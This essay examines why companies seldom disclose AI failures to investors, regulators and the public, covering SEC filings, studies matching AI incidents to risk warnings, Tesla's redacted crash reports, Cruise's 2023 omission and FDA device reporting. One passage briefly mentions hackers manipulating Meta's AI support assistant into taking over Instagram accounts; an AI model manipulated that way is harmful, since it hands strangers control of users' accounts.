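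A company can avoid this kind of half-truth without revealing much. Tesla told investors that people had already been killed or hurt in crashes involving its cars and that it expected more such crashes, but it didn't identify the crashes or explain what the software did. The threat of liability therefore encourages companies to make broad admissions that do little to help other organisations avoid the same failure.

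The SEC has no disclosure rule specific to AI and relies on its general materiality standard. Its enforcement has so far focused on companies and advisers that exaggerated what their AI could do, and lawsuits over AI disclosures remain few, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation*. For now, a company has more reason to worry about overstating its AI's abilities than about omitting a failure.

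### The rule for cyberattacks

Since 2023, a separate rule for cyberattacks has given listed companies four business days to report a cyber incident on Form 8-K after deciding it is material. The report must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect. Companies must also explain each year how they manage cyber risk. Some AI incidents fall under these rules because they are also cyberattacks. In April 2026, for example, hackers manipulated Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. If the assistant had locked people out through its own errors, the cyber rule would probably not have applied.

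The rule has had opponents from the start. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda complained that companies would have to keep reassessing an incident's effects and amending their reports, which they don't have to do after announcing a merger, for instance. DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) describes a failed attempt in Congress to overturn the rule in November 2023 and a stronger push after the SEC's majority became Republican in 2025.

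That May, five banking and securities groups petitioned the SEC to rescind the rule, according to SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). In April 2026 they asked it to repeal the yearly disclosure as well. According to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, they argue that confidential reports already give bank regulators what they need, while a public report shows attackers that a company is weakened. Without the rule, investors might not hear promptly of a serious attack on a bank, though regulators still would.

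This argument applies to only some AI failures. Publishing a trick that makes a chatbot reveal customers' data could invite more attacks, but reporting that a credit model underrates self-employed borrowers doesn't help attackers and might prompt other banks to check their own models.

The cyber rule was still in force in October 2026, when *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) noted that AI had no equivalent rule. The SEC is moving towards less disclosure in general. In May 2026 it proposed letting most public companies use the lighter requirements now reserved for smaller ones, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States SEC proposes significant public offering reforms* (2026).

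In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) instead propose adding an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K. It would cover events such as systematic model failures and errors that force a company to compensate many customers. Like the cyber rule, it would apply only to material incidents, so a large retailer could still choose not to disclose that its chatbot misleads 600 customers a month.

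### Matching incidents to warnings

Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well company filings reflect AI failures that became public. They collected 9,001 incidents dating from January 2016 to September 2026 from three public databases, along with 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in the incidents. They sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, false information and lack of robustness. They used language models for most of the sorting, and the models' labels agreed closely with a person's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings.

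For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company's latest annual report, or any quarterly report since, had already disclosed that type of risk. They then checked the next annual or quarterly report, and whether the company had reported the incident on a Form 8-K or its foreign equivalent. They could do this for 1,901 incidents, and most of the others involved no company that files with the SEC.

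| Did the company disclose the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned of the type of harm involved in one of two November 2024 incidents but not the other. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, which counted as disclosed because Alphabet had warned of harmful content from its AI. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, a type of harm that none of Alphabet's warnings covered.

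Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves, or 1.7%. In another 23 cases, the company's rewritten warning referred to the technology, product or harm involved. After the attack on its support assistant, Meta added AI agents to its warnings but did not acknowledge that the risk had materialised.

The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies' own incidents seem to explain little of this improvement. The researchers counted 972 times when a company began to disclose a type of risk, and 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at that company in the previous 12 months. Companies apparently added warnings in response to wider discussion of AI, so a new warning is poor evidence that a company has learned anything about its own systems.

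Companies that had only deployed an AI system gave the least warning. They had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 24% of incidents, compared with 38% for companies that had both provided and deployed the system and 58% for those that had provided it. A retailer that buys a chatbot may consider it an ordinary business tool and rely on a general warning about faulty products. The retailer may also know less about how the system can fail, since the provider can change the model without telling its customers.

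The gap may partly reflect which companies are in each group. Tesla had disclosed the risk before 93% of its incidents, mostly because it has long warned of crashes involving its driver-assistance features. The study doesn't count private drivers as deployers, so Tesla's crashes probably raise the figure for providers. The 137 companies other than the eight with the most disclosed incidents had disclosed the risk beforehand in only 17% of cases.

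### How far to trust the match

The test is lenient because a single vague sentence can count as disclosure. Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure of its Bing chatbot making things up in long conversations. In 89 of a sample of 94 incidents with disclosure both before and after the incident, the researchers found that the filing described the kind of harm that occurred. But in 43 of those 89, by one coder's count, the filing described that harm only for the company's AI as a whole or for some other system. Under a stricter test, more than half of all incidents would therefore count as undisclosed.

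The test counts only passages that mention AI or a related technology, so a bank's warning about "errors in our lending decisions" would not count. This probably makes deployers look more secretive than they are.

The share of incidents with no disclosure also depends on how broad the categories are. It fell from 50% to 42% when Allmendinger and colleagues merged the 24 types into seven groups. It fell to 26% when a warning about any AI harm counted, and the companies in those incidents had warned of no AI harm at all.

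Five large technology and car companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents, so the sample is very different from ordinary deployers. The databases also depend on news coverage, which favours large firms in English-speaking countries and misses failures that companies have kept secret. The study shows that companies seldom describe a failure to investors even when the public already knows about it, but it can't show how often a hospital chain or an insurer discloses what it finds in private.

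Chincholikar and Chawla took 307 incidents from a single database, dated 2019 to 2026 and involving 21 listed US companies, and searched the companies' filings from the 12 months after each incident. They found a description of the incident itself in four cases, or 1.3%, and a related lawsuit or investigation in three more. For 278 incidents they found only general language about the technology or the harm, and for 22 they found nothing relevant. They call the last two groups, 97.7% of the total, the "AI incident disclosure shadow".

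Chincholikar and Chawla's finding that 91% of incidents came with general language is higher than the 50% in the larger study because they accepted a passage that matched either the technology or the harm. Only 84 of the 278 incidents had language that matched both. The two studies also cover many of the same companies and use some of the same records, so their agreement that companies rarely report specific incidents is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were independent.

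The studies' findings on deployers seem to conflict. Chincholikar and Chawla found that companies described two of the 14 incidents in which they had only deployed the system, and none of the 58 in which they had only developed it. Their finding concerns reports made after an incident, while the 24% figure concerns warnings given beforehand. The difference between roles also depends on two cases, and would be statistically insignificant if either were reclassified.

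### Small losses or the wrong test

A simple explanation is that most AI incidents are too small to matter to the owners of a very large company. An incident that costs $10 million is 0.0025% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $400 billion. The cases that companies reported fit this explanation. Zillow, a property company, disclosed charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment after suspending and restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car business. Most of the other cases that Chincholikar and Chawla found had led to lawsuits or investigations. On this view, the filings work as intended, and investors would gain little from a long list of small mistakes.

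Allmendinger and colleagues conclude, more critically, that a test based on investors' interests misses harm to everyone else. Companies had made no matching disclosure for 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society. They had disclosed the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as false output or unreliable software, but in only 2% of cases involving damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power. The pattern persisted within Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so it doesn't simply reflect differences between companies.

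Fraud incidents suggest that companies leave out risks that are unlikely to cost them much, even when the harm to others is severe. Scammers who run deepfake advertisements on Facebook can ruin their victims, but US law largely shields the platform from liability for what other people post. Companies had not disclosed the risk in 42% of fraud incidents. People can sue a company that discriminates against them, yet more than half of the discrimination incidents also had no matching disclosure. The threat of a lawsuit is evidently not enough to make companies disclose a risk when the likely payout is small compared with the size of the company.

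Both explanations can be true, because an incident can be trivial to shareholders and still be serious for the people it hurt. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have threatened the company's finances, in which case investors also missed something they were entitled to know. Allmendinger and colleagues can't tell whether any did, because they saw what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost those companies. Linking each incident to later fines, settlements and share-price falls would help to find out.

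If the incidents really did cost the companies little money, enforcing the present rules more strictly would not change much. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest two remedies. Regulators could fine companies heavily enough to make harm to outsiders material, or the law could require **double materiality**, under which a company reports its effects on other people as well as the risks to itself. Injuries in US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, which is some evidence that disclosing such harm to investors can reduce it. But a mine's injuries are much easier to count than a model's mistakes, and nonprofit hospitals and family-owned retailers do not file annual reports with the SEC.

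## Competitors, and what a company gains by publishing

A company with little to fear from courts or investors may still withhold a report of a failure because a rival could use it. Competition can also encourage publication, since some companies want to look better than their rivals. Both effects are especially clear with driverless cars, where companies that must report crashes to the same US regulator have made very different choices about what the public can read.

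### What a rival can learn from a failure

A lender's credit model might underrate self-employed applicants because it treats irregular income as a warning sign, and so turn away 1,000 a year who would have repaid. If each loan would have earned $400 and the lender publishes the flaw before fixing it, a rival could advertise to self-employed borrowers and take up to $400,000 a year in profit. Fixing the model removes most of this risk, so the risk justifies delaying publication by some months but not withholding the finding permanently.

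A good explanation of the failure might also reveal the lender's data sources and design, such as which supplier sells it bank-transaction records and how the lender turns them into a score. Carmakers make the same argument. In one request to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Tesla said that releasing a set of documents would show which data its cars record and how it investigates incidents. In another, it said the documents might reveal how it learns from its vehicles and handles customer service.

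Rivals can also learn what not to try. They can study a competitor's products but seldom hear about the ones it abandoned. If a retailer spends $2 million on a voice assistant for refunds and gives up because the assistant mishears order numbers, a rival that reads the explanation can avoid the same expense, which benefits the public but not the retailer.

The simplest use of a failure report requires no technical insight at all. A rival's sales staff can show it to customers.

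### Telling a trade secret from an embarrassment

In US law, a trade secret is broadly information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A company may lose sales when an embarrassing error rate gets out, so the rate can seem to fit this definition. In 1983 a federal appeals court, ruling on records about lens implants, held that competitive harm means harm from rivals using the information, not from bad publicity or unhappy customers.

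The rule for public-records requests has since loosened. In 2019 the Supreme Court dropped the requirement that companies show substantial competitive harm, and asked mainly whether they actually keep the information private. But under a 2016 amendment, an agency that withholds a record must also foresee harm from releasing it. In a 2024 case summarised by the Justice Department (2024), the judge looked for a link between the specified harm and the specified information.

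A practical test is whether a competitor could do anything with the information besides show it to customers. A rival could use the lender's weakness with self-employed borrowers to choose whom to approach, so that information passes the test until the lender fixes the weakness. A chatbot's 3% error rate fails, because knowing it doesn't help anyone build a better chatbot. The design of a laser sensor clearly passes. In 2018 Uber gave Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, shares worth about $245 million to settle a lawsuit over sensor designs that a former Waymo engineer had allegedly taken.

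The company's claim is also weaker if customers can already see the information, if the company publishes the same kind of figure when it is flattering, or if it blacks out a whole page to protect one number. None of these is conclusive. For example, a company may black out the whole page because its lawyers don't have time to go through it line by line.

### Why companies publish anything

*Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 studies of companies that publish scientific papers. It groups the incentives into five categories: access to outside knowledge, hiring and keeping researchers, patent strategy, reputation, and sales. Access to knowledge came up most often, in 35% of the studies, and sales least often, in 17%. These percentages measure how often scholars have written about each incentive, not how strongly it affects companies. Most of the company-level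 studies covered a single industry, often one that does a lot of research, such as drugs or chemicals.

Rotolo and colleagues list 17 ways in which publishing can benefit a company. None is specifically about admitting that a product failed, but some could still give a company reason to report a failure.

Publishing can help a company hire researchers. Many scientists accept lower pay from an employer that lets them publish, and companies that forbid it may have to pay more. But researchers want papers that impress their peers. Twitter's study of biased image cropping could impress them, but a list of wrong answers that a retailer's AI gave about refunds could not, even if other retailers might find it useful.

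The wish to increase sales mostly gives companies a reason to publish successes. Drug companies publish trials partly because doctors trust a good journal more than an advertisement. In one sample of newly approved drugs cited in the review, there were on average about 19 papers and 23 patents per drug. But a cautious buyer may distrust a vendor that admits no weaknesses. A company selling sepsis software could gain by publishing which types of patient its model handles badly, especially if hospitals would find out in a pilot anyway.

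Publishing can also help a company set the standards by which others judge its product. This gives it a reason to publish *methods* for measuring failure, though it will prefer measures on which it does well. Waymo, for example, has published a series of papers on how to compare driverless cars with human drivers.

Companies may publish to win credit with regulators. In July 2026 NHTSA let the robotaxi company Zoox put cars without manual controls into commercial service, with a limit of 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* notes that the exemption depends on continued data reporting. Zoox therefore has good reason to be frank with its regulator, but less reason to be frank with the public, because a confidential report can earn the same credit.

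Two other motives favour reports of failure more directly. One is to put pressure on a vendor. A hospital that makes up 0.5% of a vendor's sales may get nowhere by complaining privately about a faulty model, but a published test could prompt the vendor's other customers to complain too. This works best for a hospital that could switch vendors, because one that can't has to keep dealing with a vendor it has angered. The other motive is to correct a hostile account. Once the public believes something worse than the truth, even an unflattering report can improve a company's reputation.

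Companies might also publish failures because they expect others to do the same. The literature on scientific publishing describes companies that share findings but stop sharing with those that never contribute. This exchange is easier to sustain among a few robotaxi operators than among thousands of retailers, who can't tell which of their rivals are withholding theirs.

### The US crash-reporting order

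Since 2021, NHTSA has required more than 100 carmakers, suppliers and operators to report certain crashes. The reporting rules depend on the type of driving system. *Level 2 driver assistance* steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road the whole time. An *automated driving system* can do all of the driving, at least under some conditions. Tesla's Autopilot and its Full Self-Driving (FSD) for private owners are Level 2, while Waymo's cars and Tesla's robotaxis use automated driving systems.

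NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current terms, which run from June 2025 until April 2028. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
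| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

For automated cars, companies must also report less costly damage if no other vehicle was involved or if the automated car struck something. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

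NHTSA publishes most of each report. A company can ask it to keep only three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of what happened. The company is supposed to mark the specific words it wants to protect. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency withholds whatever a company has properly marked until its chief counsel rules on the request, so a passage may be blacked out even if the agency has not agreed that it is confidential.

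### What Tesla withholds

Tesla asks to keep all three items confidential in almost every Level 2 report. It has blacked out 99.9% of the written accounts, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), an investigation for the electric-car news site Electrek. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's Level 2 reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, so most of the public record of these crashes doesn't describe what happened.

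Reporters can recover some of it by matching the place, time and car model in a report with local news. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases from October 2025 that Electrek matched this way, one in Florida and one in Arizona. In each, a Tesla Model 3 stopped in a live freeway lane with driver assistance confirmed as engaged, other vehicles hit it, and the driver died. The missing accounts, which NHTSA can read but other drivers can't, might explain why the cars stopped. The Dutch regulator, which approved a version of FSD in April 2026, also sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

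The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the missing details. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* reports Tesla's argument that rivals could use them to judge how well each version of its system works and perhaps to count the crashes linked to each. Teslarati's *Tesla cites competitive harm in attempt to keep certain crash data private* reports the Post's point that owners can already see which version their own car runs. The judge mostly sided with Tesla. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that he found the versions and written accounts confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm. He was not persuaded that revealing whether a car was within its intended operating conditions would cause such harm.

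Tesla's argument about versions has some force. A rival that saw night-time crashes fall after one update could guess which design change had worked. But it would also need to know how many miles each version had driven, and Tesla doesn't have to report that. The argument for hiding every written account is weaker, partly because of what Tesla did next.

In May 2026 Tesla released accounts of all 17 robotaxi crashes it had reported between July 2025 and March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reprints a summary of each, and notes that Waymo, Zoox and every other operator of automated cars had provided such accounts all along. In seven of the crashes, another road user ran into a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward. One crash involved a dog, and another a reversing car. In the other eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a chain,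 a pole or a parked truck. A remote operator was driving in two of those eight.

These accounts are a few sentences long and reveal almost nothing about the software. They also made Tesla look better than the count alone had, although Tesla wrote them and an outside investigator might assign blame differently. The accounts of the two remote-driving crashes are the most embarrassing and would be useful to any company that uses remote operators. Tesla seems to have continued the new practice, since The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* includes a public account of a robotaxi hitting a pothole in Dallas in September 2026.

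Tesla still tries to keep some safety information from the public. In March 2026 it asked NHTSA to keep data on eight reported crashes confidential, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). NHTSA also sent Tesla 21 questions about the Cybercab, its new robotaxi, and the public version of the answers contained no information, according to Rivers's *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026).

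Some details come out through the regulator instead. NHTSA investigated FSD crashes in poor visibility and disclosed that in several of them the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that an update might have affected three of the nine incidents under review. Other carmakers can learn from this kind of explanation, which became public because NHTSA published its findings.

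### Why crash counts mislead

*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla owners had 236 reportable driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. That was a record, even though NHTSA had stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only consequence was a tow. More people may have been using the software for more miles, so the record doesn't show that the software got worse.

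If one company has 200 crashes in 400 million miles and another has 20 in 10 million, the first has ten times as many crashes but only a quarter of the crash rate. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report their mileage or the number of cars they run, so nobody can calculate these rates from its data alone. Some carmakers also learn of more crashes than others. A Tesla can transmit crash data to the company almost at once, while another manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. This partly explains Tesla's 85% share of the reports.

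The robotaxi figures have the same problem. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) describes a service that began with about a dozen cars. By October 2026, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimated the fleet at 1,000. If the number of crashes per month had stayed the same over that period, crashes per car would have fallen steeply.

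Even a correct crash rate needs a matched human baseline, which is the rate for people driving similar cars on similar roads, with the same definition of a crash. In June 2026 two US senators, drawing on a Reuters investigation, wrote to NHTSA that Tesla's safety claims for FSD lacked one (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla had counted crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag and compared them with national figures for crashes that required a tow, which include many milder ones. It had also compared its fairly new cars with a much older national fleet with fewer safety features. And it counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before impact, Tesla's method leaves the crash out.

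Waymo's comparison is much better matched. Its researchers published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The study compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities and adjusted for where the cars drove. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The company also posts its mileage and a list of crashes that outsiders can check against its reports to NHTSA. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer that worked with Waymo, found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Insurance claims are a useful check because the injured person files them, although Waymo still supplied the mileage.

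Deaths are too rare for such precision. A fleet that causes r deaths per mile has a probability of e^(−rm) of driving m miles without a death. That probability falls to 5% when m is about 3/r. For a fleet no safer than human drivers, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 275 million miles. The research institute RAND published this calculation in 2016. A company with a few million miles and no deaths has therefore shown very little about whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

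Crash data also miss failures that don't end in a crash. The senators want NHTSA to collect reports of cars that block emergency crews or break traffic laws, and they cite a news report in which officials said that five Waymo cars had blocked first responders during a shooting. The agency has said its order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to rank companies. For that purpose, the missing written accounts matter more than the missing mileage data, because an investigator looking for a defect needs to know what happened.

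### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had been publishing favourable figures. In September 2023 it reported that its cars had been in 65% fewer collisions in their first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, trapped underneath, at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

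By the time Cruise met city, state and federal officials the next day, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. Cruise's staff planned to play the full video without explaining it. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise told the officials what they had missed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Cruise also gave reporters a statement that said the car had braked hard but did not mention what followed, and it did not correct the statement after learning more.

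The written record is less open to dispute. In its first reports to NHTSA under the crash-reporting order, Cruise described the impact but left out the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it considered the cars unsafe and believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff.

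Cruise later paid fines of $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA, which also required extra reporting. In November 2024 it admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The three fines totaled about $2.1 million, less than Cruise lost on an average day in 2023. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing its cost and growing competition.

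A law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but didn't find that employees had set out to deceive officials. Its report is detailed and damaging, though Cruise paid for it. The omission helped Cruise little, because officials learned of the dragging within two weeks.

It's unclear from the case how much the concealment hurt the company, because the DMV might have suspended the permits for the dragging alone. But the case does show that a regulator's power over permits can matter far more than its fines. A retailer doesn't need a permit to run a chatbot, so it has much less to lose by withholding details of a failure.

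### Whether openness follows from good results

Waymo has good results and publishes them, as the theory of selective disclosure predicts. If its record worsened, it might publish less. Cruise published its favourable comparison days before it omitted the dragging of a pedestrian from its reports, and Tesla promotes its safety statistics while hiding the accounts of individual crashes.

But good results don't fully explain why companies publish. In 2020 Waymo published a study of 6.1 million miles in Arizona that described 18 real collisions and 29 more that its simulations suggested would have happened if a safety driver hadn't taken over. Waymo had driven only about 65,000 of those miles without anyone at the wheel, far too few to show that its cars were safer than human drivers. Tesla hid its accounts of robotaxi crashes for months although most of the crashes were harmless, so secrecy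 is not a reliable sign of a terrible record.

Waymo is also more open about outcomes than about how its cars work. In 2022 it won a court order in California that kept parts of its permit application secret, including how its cars handle some emergencies and how it analyses crashes. Some of that would pass the trade-secret test. In late 2025 a school district in Austin, Texas, rather than Waymo, revealed that the company's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally. Waymo then recalled its software. The problem hadn't shown up in crash comparisons because the cars hadn't hit anyone.

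The best evidence that a company's openness doesn't depend on good results would be that it kept publishing the same measures on the same schedule through a bad year. A company could make this easier to check by announcing in advance what it will publish and when. Researchers could also test whether robotaxi operators release their comparisons mainly after good quarters.

NHTSA could test this more directly because it already holds the full version of every report. Its reviewers could judge a random sample of Tesla's blacked-out accounts alongside comparable accounts from other carmakers, and the agency could publish how often each company's software appeared to be at fault. If Tesla's appeared to be at fault no more often than the others', embarrassment would be a less likely reason for the secrecy. The reviewers could also count how many accounts contain anything a competitor could use.

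## Hospitals and medical device makers

US makers of medical devices, like carmakers, must report some failures to a federal regulator that publishes most of what it receives. Hospitals also send confidential reports to safety organisations, and a few test AI models themselves and publish the results in journals. If a navigation system misleads a surgeon during an operation, someone will probably report it, but a model's failure to flag sick patients may go unnoticed until somebody compares its scores with the patients' outcomes.

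### Reports to the device regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI products, and publishes reports of their failures in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). A manufacturer must normally report within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. Hospitals, doctors and patients may report malfunctions that hurt nobody, but they don't have to. Most near misses therefore reach the database only if the manufacturer hears of them.

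A typical report names the product and its maker, classifies the event as a death, injury or malfunction, and gives a short account of it, often followed by the manufacturer's assessment. The FDA removes patients' identities and trade secrets before publication.

US law reduces the legal risk of reporting. A report is not an admission that the device caused the harm, and plaintiffs can't use a hospital's report in a private lawsuit unless whoever filed the report knew it was false. Manufacturers' reports don't have this protection from use in lawsuits.

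### Why a wrong prediction rarely counts as a malfunction

Under the FDA's rules, a device malfunctions if it fails to meet its performance specifications or otherwise to perform as intended. This definition works well for a pump that stops but badly for software that finds bleeding on brain scans. If the software catches 90% of cases, as its maker says, it should miss ten of every 100 patients with bleeding, so a single miss doesn't show that anything is wrong with it.

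A hospital can tell whether the software falls short only by counting its misses, and even then it is difficult with few patients. Software that misses four of a hospital's first 20 patients with bleeding has caught 80% of them, but software that catches 90% on average would do at least that badly about 13% of the time.

A hospital that counts the cases an AI device misses often has no public figure to compare with its count. Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, only 166 (24%) had a public summary that gave the device's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches. Only 31 summaries described the demographics of the patients in the tests.

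Doctors may also have no reason to suspect the software. If a patient with an undetected infection deteriorates, the infection is an obvious explanation, and the doctor may never look up the risk score the software gave the night before.

Reports are therefore few. For the same 691 devices, the database held reports of 489 adverse events: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. These involved only 36 of the devices (5.2%). The other 655 may have worked well, but hospitals may also have rarely used them or failed to notice their mistakes.

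Cohen (2025), a Harvard law professor, assessed reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system can't properly establish whether they are safe and effective. Most of the reports were about two products, so the total is weak evidence about AI devices in general. Many reports are also too vague to use. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports on AI devices and judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108, while another 148 gave too little information to tell.

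Recalls sometimes reveal more than individual reports do. A medical device recall can be a software correction as well as the removal of a product. Manufacturers recalled 40 of the 691 devices a total of 113 times, and 85 of those recalls were for software problems. At least one recall was for software whose low sensitivity had delayed diagnosis and treatment, a kind of failure that tends not to appear in individual reports.

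It is less clear whether better testing before sale prevents recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) followed 903 devices. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, typically after about 15 months. Devices with no information on clinical studies had a 39% higher recall rate than devices with published studies, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to 252% higher, so the data are compatible with no effect.

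### The TruDi navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, an investigation from February 2026, found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

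Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had given surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued in Texas. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it. Reuters could not verify the allegations, partly because a court order keeps the supporting records confidential.

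Acclarent denies the claims and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong. It said no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

The reports can't settle this dispute, because nobody has published how many operations used TruDi in each period. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but if surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation barely changed. The FDA also warns that several reports can describe the same incident, and lawsuits and news coverage can prompt people to report events they otherwise wouldn't have. Stronger evidence would come from comparing injury rates in similar operations with and without the AI features, or from checking the position the system displayed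 against a scan taken at the same moment.

A sharp rise is still a good reason to investigate, and the database exists mainly to give such early warnings. But the FDA may now be less able to follow them up. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit left during the government's cost-cutting in 2025. The health department replied that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product and is still recruiting.

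Some wrong predictions do reach the database. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's AI heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the other reports to data display problems, but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each. Another report said that Sonio Detect, which analyses fetal ultrasound images, had mislabelled body parts. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report didn't indicate a safety issue.

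Mistakes like these are probably easier to report because a person can see them. A sonographer who sees the wrong label on a leg knows at once that the software has failed, but a nurse who sees a falsely low sepsis score doesn't.

### Confidential reports to patient safety organisations

A failure below the FDA's threshold can still be reported to a **patient safety organisation**, which collects reports from many hospitals, analyses them and advises on prevention. Congress created this voluntary system in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 because hospitals feared that honest accounts of mistakes would end up in court.

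The act protects "patient safety work product", which includes reports that a hospital prepares for one of these organisations and the analysis that follows. With narrow exceptions, plaintiffs can't obtain this material or use it in court, and anyone who discloses it improperly risks a fine. The protection is in some ways stronger than legal privilege, since a hospital doesn't need to involve a lawyer or expect a lawsuit.

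The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act doesn't protect medical records, or documents that a hospital keeps for purposes other than reporting to its safety organisation. Suppose an analyst counts the patients a sepsis model has missed. An injured patient's lawyer probably can't get the count if the analyst made it within the hospital's system for reporting to that organisation, but probably can if it was made for the committee that decides whether to renew the vendor's contract. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court also held that the act doesn't protect incident reports that state law requires hospitals to keep.

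The same protection can make a finding harder to publish later. Before releasing protected material, a hospital generally has to remove details that identify the patients, staff and institutions involved, or get permission from each provider the material identifies. An analyst who hopes to write a paper may therefore prefer to keep her work out of the system, although plaintiffs may then be able to obtain it in a lawsuit.

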